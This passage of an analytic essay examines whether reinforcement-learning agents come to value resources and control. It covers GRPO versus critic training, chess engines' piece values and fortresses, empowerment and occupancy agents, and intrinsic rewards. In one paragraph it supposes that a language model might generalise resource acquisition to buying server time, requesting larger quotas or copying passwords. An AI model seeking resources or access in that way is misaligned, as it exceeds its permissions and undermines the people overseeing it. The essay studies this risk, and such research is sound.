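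The actor and the critic were separate outputs of one shared network, so they learned different things from the same visual features, probably because they were trained for different tasks. The critic had to predict how soon and how reliably the reward would come, and a nearby wall is an excellent predictor of that. The actor only had to choose the next move, and moving right was nearly always correct. Neither was trained on what lies beyond the wall, because training episodes ended at the coin.

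The CoinRun actor still behaved as if it valued being further to the right, but an observer could learn this only from its behaviour, and the critic's estimates would have been misleading. Similarly, the Crafter critic's lower estimates for a well-stocked inventory do not show that the actor loses interest in gathering. CoinRun is only one game, and its critic and actor may have diverged more than most, but it shows that an agent can have an inflated value estimate for something without wanting it.

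### Training without a critic

Much reinforcement learning on language models does not use a critic at all. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt i gets the advantage

Â_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight attempts succeed and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

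Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after GRPO's success with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO is still common in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using it to train separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, which then taught a single model. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) calls GRPO the predominant algorithm in recent research on language model agents. The method in *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also has no critic, but it needs only one attempt per problem because it compares each attempt with the average of the whole batch.

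Researchers are using critics again, however, particularly for long tasks. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with a critic-based method that outperformed GRPO on coding and reasoning, and developers used it for the large open model GLM-5.2. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, matched or beat group-based training on mathematics. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, found that a lightweight critic did worse than GRPO on single-turn reasoning but better on multi-turn agent tasks. In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that critics helped most when each update used few attempts, and that GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks. Budgets, access and spare computing capacity also matter most in long agent tasks, so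 it would be premature to drop the value-based argument for language models.

### The argument without value estimates

For a system trained without a critic, the argument has to concern tendencies to act:

1. In many training tasks, attempts in which the agent acquires resources earn more than attempts in which it does not.
2. Each update makes the actions in the better attempts more likely, partly by strengthening features that the tasks share.
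3. The tendency to acquire resources therefore carries over to new tasks.
4. It persists where resources are useless, unless training has made acquiring them there costly.

This is close to Turner's argument. The sharing of credit carries over almost unchanged from the value-based version. Suppose the shared and narrow weights from the K-task model now add up to a preference z for fetching the resource, and the agent fetches it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If all weights start at zero, the shared weight again holds 90 percent of the total after nine equally trained tasks. If the agent learned to fetch the resource 99 percent of the time in training, it will fetch it 98 percent of the time in a tenth task. If the agent can also see whether a resource is usable, but never encountered an unusable one in training, it still fetches an unusable one 90 percent of the time.

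In the value-based version, training on a few tasks with worthless resources sharply reduced the overvaluation because it corrected value estimates that were too high. This remedy works less well for a policy-gradient agent, which has no such estimates to correct. If fetching a useless resource doesn't affect the reward, attempts that fetch it and attempts that leave it earn the same on average, so the tendency to fetch it doesn't change. Training weakens the tendency only if fetching uses up time, money or an opportunity that affects the reward. Compared with the value-based version, this makes it easier to explain why an agent acquires useless resources when doing so doesn't reduce its reward, but harder to explain why it would when doing so does.

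A tendency to fetch a resource also tracks the resource's worth less closely than a value estimate does. A value estimate stops growing when it matches the return, whereas a tendency can keep growing as long as fetching the resource does better than not fetching it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a task that gives a reward of 10 for success has no more influence than one that gives 1. The strength of a tendency therefore depends on how often and how consistently fetching the resource helped, and depends little on how much it helped.

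GRPO reinforces all the actions in a successful attempt at once, so it has no direct counterpart to the backward spread of value from chest to key. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that something similar remains. In a simplified model with continuous actions, they show that the signal passing backward through the network during an update equals, on average, the rate at which expected return changes with the network's internal state. Real language models choose discrete tokens, so for them this holds only approximately, and the approximation is best when the model is nearly certain of its next token. They conclude that training without a critic still carries value information. But this information exists in the update, and its presence there does not give the trained model a value estimate to consult when choosing an action.

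When the familiar way of getting a resource is blocked, an agent that searches for situations it values would behave differently from one with only a tendency to act. In a maze where the resource is a key, the first agent could find a new way to get it, including one that training never reinforced. The second would repeat whatever resembles the actions that worked before, which might mean little more than walking toward key-shaped objects. A language model's tendencies could generalize more broadly. It may represent buying server time, requesting a larger quota and copying a password as examples of the same thing, in which case reinforcing one could strengthen the others.

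## What do chess and Go networks show about material and mobility?

Chess programs that learn by playing against themselves get a reward only when a game ends (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). They get no reward for owning a rook or having many moves available, so they must have learned any value they place on either. Pieces, which chess players call material, are resources, since a player can hold a rook for 40 moves before using it. Mobility, roughly the number of moves available to the pieces, measures a player's options. Material and mobility usually help a player win, but in some positions they do not help at all.

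### Learning what a piece is worth

Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. In 1997, Beal and Smith showed that a program could find usable piece values by itself, through temporal-difference learning on its own games. Soon afterwards, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver built KnightCap, which used a similar method to adjust many more weights while it played people online. Its rating rose by several hundred points within days.

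O'Connor, Hoag and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Difference Learning for Dragonchess*, applied the method to a chess variant played on three stacked boards. Their program estimates a position's value as a weighted sum of 40 features, including one for each type of piece. It learned the weights from the results of 22,000 games against itself. Excluding draws, it won 60 percent of its games against a program using piece values recommended by a player of the variant, and 56 percent against one using the software's default piece values. All the programs searched equally far ahead, so the advantage came from the learned weights.

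In Dragonchess, a piece called the Basilisk can freeze enemy pieces on the board above it. Some of the 40 features count frozen pieces, so the program could learn that a frozen piece is worth less than a free one. These features are close to the "resource is usable here" feature in the K-task model, except that the programmers supplied them. O'Connor and colleagues report how well the program plays with the learned weights but do not list the weights, so it is unclear how much the program discounted its frozen pieces.

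### What AlphaZero's value estimate depends on

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, has to form features such as material and mobility for itself. Its neural network receives the position of every piece, then estimates the value of the position and assigns a probability to each move. A search uses both outputs to look ahead. Training moves each value estimate directly toward the final result of the game, rather than toward later estimates as in temporal-difference learning.

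McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied copies of the network saved at intervals during a million training steps. For each copy, they approximated the value estimate v of a position by

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here each c is the score of a human chess concept in that position, and each w is a weight. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. They fitted the weights on 100,000 positions from recorded human games and tested them on another 30,000.

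McGrath and colleagues first predicted AlphaZero's estimates using only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The weights approached the conventional piece values by 128,000 training steps. The researchers then used broader concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with hand-written evaluation rules. Material began to predict AlphaZero's estimates at about 16,000 steps, followed by mobility, king safety and threats from 32,000 steps. Control of space became predictive late and contributed little.

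Before he saw these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik came to a similar view by looking at games between the saved copies. He thought the copy from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, while the one from 32,000 steps evaluated it soundly but underestimated attacks and long-term sacrifices.

Material may come first because it is easy to detect. A network can count queens almost directly from its input, but it has to work out how the pieces move to measure mobility. Another possible reason is that extra moves are worth little to a player that chooses among them almost at random, as AlphaZero does at the start of training. Its estimates should therefore give mobility more weight as its play improves. McGrath and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

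The fitted weights are averages over ordinary games, in which pieces are nearly always useful. Suppose a rook is locked in and useless in one position out of a thousand. The weights would be almost identical whether the network valued the rook in that position at five pawns or at nothing, especially because McGrath and colleagues minimised absolute errors, which gives rare exceptions little influence.

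Sacrifices also do not show whether a network values material for its own sake. *DeepChess* (2017) describes a network that often preferred to be one or two pawns down if it had good attacking chances in return. A player might do this because it valued pawns only as a means to winning, or because it valued them for their own sake but valued winning more.

### Is material an intermediate quantity?

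If AlphaZero treated material as good in itself, one might expect a material score to remain easy to read throughout the network, up to the value output. McGrath and colleagues looked for such scores with linear probes at each of the network's 20 layers. They penalised large weights so that each probe relied on only a small part of the network's activity.

In the well-trained network, probes predicted Stockfish's scores for material, threats and imbalances between the two sides' pieces best from an early layer and much less well from later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these quantities in further calculations and then discards them or stores them in a more complicated form. If so, the network uses material to estimate who will win, and the effect of material on that estimate can depend on the rest of the position.

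But Stockfish's material score includes adjustments for the position as well as a count of pieces. When McGrath and colleagues probed for the simple difference in piece counts, it became easier to read in later layers. Those layers may therefore lose only Stockfish's particular adjustments and keep the count. The probes could also have missed information spread across many parts of a layer. I think the fall in the score's readability is only weak evidence against a fixed value for material, particularly as finding the score in a late layer would not prove that the value output used it.

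### Piece values under different rules

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants with slightly different rules. They then had each version play 10,000 fast games against itself, and fitted a simple model that predicted the results from the differences in piece counts. These are some of the piece values, with a pawn set to 1:

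| Piece | Classical chess | No castling | Pawns can always advance two squares | Pawns can also move sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3.05 | 2.97 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| Bishop | 3.33 | 3.13 | 2.46 | 1.98 |
| Rook | 5.63 | 5.02 | 3.58 | 2.99 |
| Queen | 9.5 | 9.49 | 7.12 | 5.92 |

A queen is worth 9.5 pawns in classical chess but 5.92 in a variant where pawns can move sideways, mostly because the extra mobility makes pawns more valuable relative to the other pieces. The queen's value in knights changes little, from 3.1 to 3.3, and a bishop is worth about 1.1 knights in both games. Banning castling, which does not affect how pawns move, leaves the queen's value almost unchanged.

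This shows that a network learns piece values suited to the rules it trains on, but not that it can adjust them when the rules change. Each version of AlphaZero was trained on only one set of rules, so none had to lower a queen value it had learned under different rules. To test this, researchers could move the network trained on classical chess to the sideways variant and measure how long it kept undervaluing pawns.

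The values also come from the results of games, not from the networks' own value estimates, so they measure how much each piece helped these players to win. If a player lost games because it hoarded rooks, the fitted value of a rook would go down, even though that player was more attached to rooks than average.

### Fortresses

A fortress is a position in which the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break. The stronger side's extra material is useless, like the eleventh key in the maze. Unlike the maze, a fortress can be hard to recognise, because a player has to see that no sequence of moves will make progress.

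In *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, Guid and Bratko (2012) had Rybka and Houdini, two of the strongest engines of the time, evaluate 12 fortresses. When a position is really won, an engine's score normally rises as it searches deeper and finds ways to make progress. In the fortresses, the scores stayed high but soon stopped changing. In one of them, White has a queen against a bishop, and Rybka scored White 6.74 to 6.80 pawns ahead at every depth from 2 to 20 half-moves.

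A few moves before that fortress arose, White could capture Black's queen with a knight, and all the leading engines did so. The capture let Black close the position and draw. White could have won by leaving the queen alone, bringing the king and knight round to attack a pawn, and breaking through there. The engines gave up a win for material they could not use, much like an agent making a detour for a useless key.

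Programmers gave these engines a nearly fixed value for material, so the engines show how an agent with such a value behaves, but not that learning produces one. A deeper search can correct the value only if it reaches a position where the error becomes visible.

The best-known example is a puzzle from 2017 by the mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose. White has only a king and four pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and several pawns. Black can move only the bishops, which cannot attack anything on the light squares. White draws easily by moving the king on light squares and not capturing a rook or advancing the wrong pawn. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reports that the engine Fritz 13 rated Black 31.72 pawns ahead and Houdini rated Black 24.91 ahead.

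Penrose's position partly separates mobility from material. Black's queen and rooks count as material but have no mobility, while the bishops have many moves that achieve nothing. An evaluation that ignored trapped pieces but rewarded free ones would still favour Black.

The engines' mistake probably makes no difference to their play. In his ChessBase article, Frederic Friedel expected an engine playing White to hold the draw without trouble, although he had not tested older engines. An engine that rates every safe king move as almost equally hopeless can still pick one of them. Friedel contrasts this with a puzzle he published in 1992, in which White seems to be eight pawns down and can draw only by giving up even more material. He says engines choose the wrong plan there and lose.

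### Value networks in blocked positions

Some chess engines use neural networks that did not learn their values from game results. According to *Chess AI* (2021), the network that Stockfish adopted in version 12 learned to predict the score that Stockfish's handwritten evaluation would give after a moderately deep search. A network trained this way can inherit the programmers' values for pieces, so its mistakes in fortresses are weak evidence of what an agent learns when only winning is rewarded.

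Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained a 243-million-parameter network on 500 million games that an earlier AlphaZero-style program had played against itself. In one example, a fortress from a computer tournament, the network gave a 76.3 percent chance of a draw and found the only drawing move without any search. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still put its advantage at 7 pawns. For more than 100 moves, its score stayed above 3, which normally means a winning chance of over 99 percent.

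Their second example changes the amount of material directly. Black can trap a white rook by advancing a pawn, and the network gives Black a 40.3 percent chance of winning and a 54.1 percent chance of drawing. Monroe and Chalmers then removed a white pawn that makes the trap possible. Black now has more material relative to White, but its chance of winning falls to 17.1 percent and its chance of drawing rises to 77.7 percent. Counting a draw as half a win, Black's expected score drops from 0.67 to 0.56. The network evidently values a rook that is about to be trapped much less than a free one, so it does not assign each piece a fixed value.

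Monroe and Chalmers chose these positions to illustrate their network's strengths, so the examples do not show how often it gets such positions right. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues tested AlphaZero on 53 positions that included Penrose's puzzles, variations on them, fortresses and other blocked positions. They counted an answer as correct if AlphaZero's value estimate after a search was close to the true result.

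A version with a reduced training set-up got 3.64 percent right when it simulated a million lines of play per position. A fully trained version got 41 percent right with the same amount of search and 45 percent with 100 times as much. Zahavy and colleagues mention two tolerances for counting an answer as correct, so the comparison is rough, but better training seems to have helped much more than extra search. With equal thinking time, Stockfish 8, which has no neural network, got 32 percent right, and Stockfish 15, which has one, got 57 percent.

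Not all of these failures show that AlphaZero overrates material. Zahavy and colleagues report the reduced version's estimates for two of the puzzles. Before any search, it predicted that White would win both, although White has far less material. A network that simply counted pieces would have wrongly favored Black. After a search, the program correctly rated one puzzle a draw but rated Penrose's original as losing for White. Many of the test positions are also unlike any that occur in real games, and some contain more than a dozen bishops.

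In the most useful part of the study, Zahavy and colleagues started half of the reduced version's training games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions.

| Puzzle positions used in training | Positions tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 3.64% |
| All, together with a second set of puzzles | All | 96.23% |
| A random 36 | The other 17 | 88.24% |
| All except Penrose's original and its variations | Penrose's original and its variations | 11.76% |

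AlphaZero can learn that extra material is useless in a blocked position, and it quickly generalizes this to similar positions. But it solved only two of 17 puzzles from a new family. The K-task agent with no feature for usability likewise assigns correct values in its training tasks and makes mistakes in new ones. If AlphaZero had learned a general feature for "this material can make progress", it should have done much better on the new puzzles. The experiment included only a few families of blocked positions, and training on a wider range might produce such a feature.

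Zahavy and colleagues describe similar results from the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, who tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on fortresses and altered versions of them. Sometimes the program did not explore the right move enough, and sometimes it found the right move but misjudged the position. Penrose's puzzle also suggests that a program can misjudge a position and still play the right move.

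Zahavy and colleagues tested behaviour with a second set of puzzles, which required finding the right moves. Several call for giving up material to build a fortress, while others involve unusual checkmates. The fully trained AlphaZero solved 30 percent of this set and Stockfish 8 solved 47 percent, so the learned evaluation gave no advantage here. Because the set mixes different kinds of puzzle, we cannot tell how many of the failures came from reluctance to give up material.

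### Why the error can last

Fortresses give a learner unusually little feedback. Holding a useless key in the maze produced a small correction at every step only because γ was below 1. Chess programs generally set γ to 1. With that setting, a temporal-difference learner that values a fortress at 0.8 on every move has an error of 0 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 until the game ends in a draw, which can take 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

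AlphaZero avoids this delay by learning from final results, but those results can be wrong when it resigns. In 80 percent of the training games run by McGrath and colleagues, AlphaZero resigned if its expected score fell to 5 percent or less. It played the rest to the end. If it wrongly resigned a fortress, the game would count as a loss, and training on that loss would reinforce the mistake.

The games played without resignation should keep this from becoming permanent. Suppose the defender resigns the fortress in 80 percent of games and draws it in the other 20 percent. A draw is worth half a point, so the average score is 10 percent, which is above the 5 percent threshold. Once the network has learned that average, it will stop resigning and can learn that the position is a draw. This works only if the network reaches similar fortresses often enough, which strong players rarely do.

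### Go

In Go, all stones are alike, so a network has no piece values to learn. The closest equivalents to resources and options are territory, which decides the game, and liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones. A group that loses its last liberty is captured. No study seems to have measured how a Go network's value estimate depends on liberties or territory the way McGrath and colleagues did for chess concepts.

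KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, would also be a poor subject for such a study. Its designers give the network information about liberties as input and train it to predict who will own each point at the end of the game. If it represents territory well, it may not have learned to do so from winning and losing.

The closest Go equivalent of the fortress tests is a 2022 attack on KataGo by Wang and colleagues. They trained an opponent to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which the opponent then surrounded and captured. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed high until shortly before it lost the ring. It had misjudged the stones' safety, much as AlphaZero misjudged unfamiliar blocked positions. The stones would have been valuable if they had survived, so the attack doesn't show whether KataGo values useless stones. A closer test would use a group that is certain to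 survive but can no longer affect the result, and check whether the program uses moves on it that it needs elsewhere.

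## What happens when agents are rewarded for control itself?

Researchers can only infer whether AlphaZero values mobility, but some have built agents that are rewarded directly for control over their surroundings or for the number of choices open to them. These agents are designed to have the preference that, according to the argument, ordinary training may produce unintentionally. They give some idea of how an agent with that preference would behave and when the preference helps it.

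### Measuring control in bits

The best-known measure of control is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a question: is it better to own a corkscrew or not? Most people would say yes even if they have no bottle to open. Empowerment is meant to capture this kind of preparedness without referring to any goal. For an agent in situation s, it is

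E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's next action, or its next n actions, and S′ is what it observes afterwards. I is the mutual information between them, the number of bits that the observation reveals about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it actually does. This maximum is the channel capacity from the agent's actions to its later observations.

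If every action has a single certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. At a dead end, an agent that can stay or go back can reach two cells in one step, so its empowerment is 1 bit. At a junction with four exits, it can reach five cells, counting its own, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits. In a 100-cell maze used by Klyubin and colleagues, empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable cells.

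Unpredictable outcomes reduce empowerment. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes empowerment as the variety of possible observations minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If an agent has two actions, and each leads to its intended cell 90 percent of the time and to the other action's cell 10 percent of the time, its empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. The agent also has to be able to observe its effects. In a grid described by Salge and colleagues, where the agent can push a box, cells near the box have higher empowerment only if the agent can see the box.

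Unlike POWER, empowerment involves no reward functions, so it gives odd results for a leftover key. If the key opens a door to an empty room, it raises empowerment, because the agent can reach more cells. Suppose instead that the key opens nothing, it lies in a dead end, and the agent cannot put it down after picking it up. Beside the key, the agent can stay, go back or pick it up, which gives 1.58 bits of empowerment. Once it has the key, it can only stay or go back, which gives 1 bit. An agent that looked one step ahead to maximize empowerment would do better to stand next to the key forever than to take it.

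The horizon matters too. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the 100-cell maze could get from any cell to any other. Every cell would have an empowerment of 6.64 bits, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one place over another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

### Bonuses for having many actions

A much more common way to reward choice is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. On each step, the agent gets a bonus equal to a constant α, the temperature, times the entropy of its choice of action. Entropy is higher the more evenly the agent spreads its choices, and for n equally likely actions it is ln n. The best possible value of a situation becomes

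V(s) = α ln Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/α)

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a state with n actions of equal value Q has a soft value of Q + α ln n, where α is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, having four equally good actions instead of one adds 0.14. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) note in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* that most work of this kind uses entropy to help learning and leaves the ordinary reward as the main driver of behaviour.

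The bonus partly depends on what the options are worth. If one action is worth 1 and three others are worth 0.9, the extra actions add 0.07. If the three others are worth nothing, they add only about 0.00001. But in a maze with no chests left, all actions are equally worthless, so the agent gets the full bonus. The bonus also accumulates, so with γ at 0.9, four free actions on every future step are worth 1.39 in total. If opening a chest worth 1 ended the episode, the agent would do better to leave the chest closed and wander.

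Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the agent no longer favours situations with more actions if designers reward it for staying close to a uniform choice of actions. This amounts to subtracting ln n from the entropy, where n is the number of available actions.

They want to keep the preference, however, and drop the ordinary reward instead. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to spread itself over as many future paths of actions and states as possible. Its expected reward on each step is

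α H(action) + β H(next state, given the action)

where H is entropy and the weights α and β are set by hand. The second term pays the agent for unpredictable outcomes, which empowerment subtracts.

The three measures can disagree sharply about a single step, even where no task reward is left:

| Situation | Empowerment | Entropy bonus at temperature 0.1 | Occupancy reward, both weights 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
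| Dead end: stay or go back | 1 bit | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Junction: stay or take one of four exits | 2.32 bits | 0.16 | 1.61 |
| Five buttons that all open the same door | 0 bits | 0.16 | 1.61 |
| Five buttons that each lead to a random one of five rooms | 0 bits | 0.16 | 3.22 |

The last two columns assume that the agent picks each action with equal probability. A value estimate trained on return would settle at 0 in all four situations.

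### What the agents do without a task

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an occupancy agent in an arena of four rooms with a food source in each. Moving and waiting both used energy, and an agent that ran out could not act again. The occupancy agent filled its reserve, travelled through all four rooms and went straight to food when its energy ran low. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one food source, and an agent that moved at random starved before it had seen much of the arena.

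In another test, a mouse agent had to get past a cat to reach food. It often lured the cat around an obstacle to leave the food unguarded, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. An agent rewarded for staying alive did the same, but 90 percent of its circuits were clockwise. A simulated four-legged robot learned to stand and walk with no reward except entropy, and sometimes jumped or spun.

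None of these agents was directly rewarded for eating or surviving. They stayed alive because the researchers defined death as a state with only one available action, in which entropy is zero forever. Kiefer argues that a survival instinct is implicit in this set-up, and that the agents' apparently goal-directed behaviour depends on it. The entropy of a choice among actions is also never negative, so an occupancy agent, unlike the Crafter agent, can't lose reward by living longer.

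Empowerment produced much narrower behaviour. In the four-room arena, an agent that maximised its empowerment over five steps went back and forth between the middle of a room and a food source. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, found something similar on a 25-cell grid with food in two opposite corners, where the agent had to visit a corner to tell whether it had food. The empowerment agent settled near one corner, at least partly because it looked only five steps ahead and the other corner was eight steps away. With five possible actions at each step, extending the horizon from five steps to ten increases the number of action sequences to compare from 3,125 to almost 10 million.

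The occupancy agent moved between the two corners about 13.3 times per thousand steps. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared it with an agent based on active inference, a theory in which agents seek observations that are both preferred and informative. When they tuned the active inference agent to live about as long as the occupancy agent, it switched corners only 3.8 times per thousand steps.

Rewarding agents for variety can draw them to places where they have no control. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one room noisy, so that an agent there moved at random whatever it tried to do. When the reward put a positive weight on unpredictable outcomes, short-sighted agents were drawn to this room. More far-sighted agents spent less time there because they could not reliably get food.

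These experiments provide little evidence about hoarding, because the agents could store only a fixed amount of energy (30 units in one experiment and up to 100 in the other) and so could not stockpile food they would never use. When their reserves were full, they spent the energy on moving around.

They also don't test whether a reward for control helps an agent with a task. That should depend on where the task's reward lies. An agent that maximises empowerment will balance a pole on a moving cart without being told to, because small pushes make the most difference when the pole is upright. But Salge and colleagues point out that such an agent will not seek a goal state with low empowerment, such as a chest at the end of a long corridor.

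### Control over things that do not matter

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that counting outcomes regardless of their worth can go badly wrong. In their example, a robot assists a person without knowing which of four goals the person has. The robot can offer the person one of two interfaces for three steps.

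Suppose a robot can offer a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The first is a board of seven switches that blocks the way to all four goals. The person can flip one switch or none on each step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second freezes the switches but lets the person go directly to one of the four goals on any of the three steps, or to none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would offer the board, even though it is useless to the person. Adding more switches widens the gap without limit.

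Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, whereas Klyubin and colleagues count only where the agent ends up. The outcome is the same if we count only final states, since the board has 64 of them, or 6 bits, and the second interface has five, or 2.32 bits.

The alternative measure, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take from Heitzig and Potham, starts from goals. For each goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person would reach it if they pursued it. Individual power is then

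log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ

where ζ is at least 1, and larger values favour goals the person can reach reliably. The second interface scores 2, because all four probabilities are 1. The switchboard scores minus infinity, because all four are 0.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that individual power sets a minimum for empowerment, as long as no outcome satisfies two goals at once. A person who is certain to reach whichever of four goals they choose must have at least 2 bits of empowerment. If there are two goals and the person reaches the chosen one 90 percent of the time, the minimum is 0.53 bits. The reverse does not hold, because a person with any amount of empowerment may still be unable to reach any of the goals.

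Even when every outcome is somebody's goal, the measures often disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each, in which eight actions led with varying probabilities to five outcomes, all of them goals. They ranked the situations in each environment twice, once by empowerment and once by the minimum derived from individual power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, so the two rankings ordered roughly four in five pairs of situations the same way. Real environments contain many things that nobody cares about, so agreement there could be much worse.

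The one-way connection helps explain why an agent could learn to value control. An agent that reliably achieves many different things must have control, so control will be present throughout a successful training history. But if a learner trained on return spends time at the switchboard and gets no return, the weight it places on control should fall, as the weight on a resource did when the K-task model included worthless tasks. A reward for empowerment would stay at 9 bits however long the agent played with the board.

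Increasing one agent's control can also reduce another's. Salge and colleagues describe environments where one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 percent of the generated environments.

### Why a designer might add such a reward

Given these problems, it may seem strange to reward anything except the result one wants. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason. They separate fitness, which is what the designer or evolution ultimately cares about, from reward, which is what the agent learns from. They then search for the reward function whose agent achieves the highest fitness over its lifetime:

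r* = argmax_r E[ F(lifetime of an agent trained on r) ]

Rewarding fitness directly would be enough for an agent with unlimited time and ability, but it can be a terrible choice for a limited one. In one experiment, a simulated bird searched for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. It could see the worm only once it reached the end, and after it ate, a new worm appeared in one of the other two corridors. The bird could not remember which corridors it had already checked, and it expected worms where it had found them before.

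| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best found: mostly for actions not taken recently, partly for eating | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating got stuck. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.989 to doing something the bird had not done recently and 0.147 to eating.

Another experiment compared about 54,000 reward functions for agents whose food was in boxes. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function favoured opening boxes even when the agent was hungry, so the agent practised opening them during that time and could eat as soon as food appeared. This is close to rewarding a means for its own sake. Such a preference can also be too strong, since some of the other reward functions led agents to open boxes more often but eat less.

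The extra reward helps by making up for the agent's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, used the same corridors but let the bird see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The reward for variety helped at intermediate planning depths. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no extra reward could improve on rewarding worms alone. If this holds more generally, designers would have less reason to build such drives into more capable agents.

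Neither set of experiments tested a reward for control. The candidates included rewards for novelty and for particular states of the boxes, but none for empowerment or the number of available options. Sorg and colleagues came closest, in a world with a dark room where the agent could not tell two squares apart. The best reward function they found penalised moves that the agent's model predicted badly. With it, the agent took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 when it was rewarded only for eating. Empowerment also falls where outcomes are hard to predict, but this penalty was designed to detect errors in the agent's model, not randomness in the world, and it did not reward having more options. There is good evidence that an extra drive can help when reward is hard to find, but most of it concerns curiosity.

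Researchers still search for rewards in this way. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared 312,130 reward functions in each of two environments, and *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) gives language models essentially the same task. An automated search could conceivably add a reward for control without anyone deciding to, because the agents that had it scored well. Evolution may have done something similar, which would be one explanation for why people and other animals prefer to have control.

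### Installed drives and learned value

A drive that a designer installs and a value that an agent learns can look identical for a while. The chest agent valued a useless key at 0.8, and an error of −0.08 per step corrected that estimate. If a designer rewarded the agent with 0.08 per step for holding a key, the error would be 0.08 + 0.72 − 0.8 = 0. The estimate of 0.8 would then be correct, and further training in empty rooms would not change it.

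Singh and colleagues make the same distinction in psychological terms. A primary reward is built in and stays rewarding, while a secondary reward becomes rewarding by predicting a primary one and loses its effect unless the two continue to occur together. They compare a learned value function to secondary reward and treat intrinsic motivation as primary. On that view, an agent that keeps learning would not develop a lasting drive to collect keys just because keys had repeatedly led to success.

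In all the experiments with empowerment and occupancy, the researchers built in the preference for control, so the results cannot show how often it would arise from training on ordinary rewards. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal. They say the work so far is not conclusive, and suggest evolving agents for some other objective and checking whether their empowerment rises.

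That test would show whether selection for other things produces agents with more control, but not whether the agents want it. To test whether they have learned to value control, researchers could use pairs of situations with equal returns but unequal options, like those needed to test for a general power feature. If an agent trained only on return consistently assigned higher value to the situations with more empowerment, and gave up some reward to reach them, then ordinary training would have produced something like the preference that these researchers had to build in.

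## Do animals and people value choice and wealth beyond what these bring?

Since at least 1970, psychologists have given animals and people a similar test. They offer a subject two situations with the same reward, only one of which includes a choice, and see which the subject prefers. Having control brings no extra reward, so a preference for choosing must come from evolution, learning, or some difference between the situations that the researchers overlooked.

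### Choosing to choose

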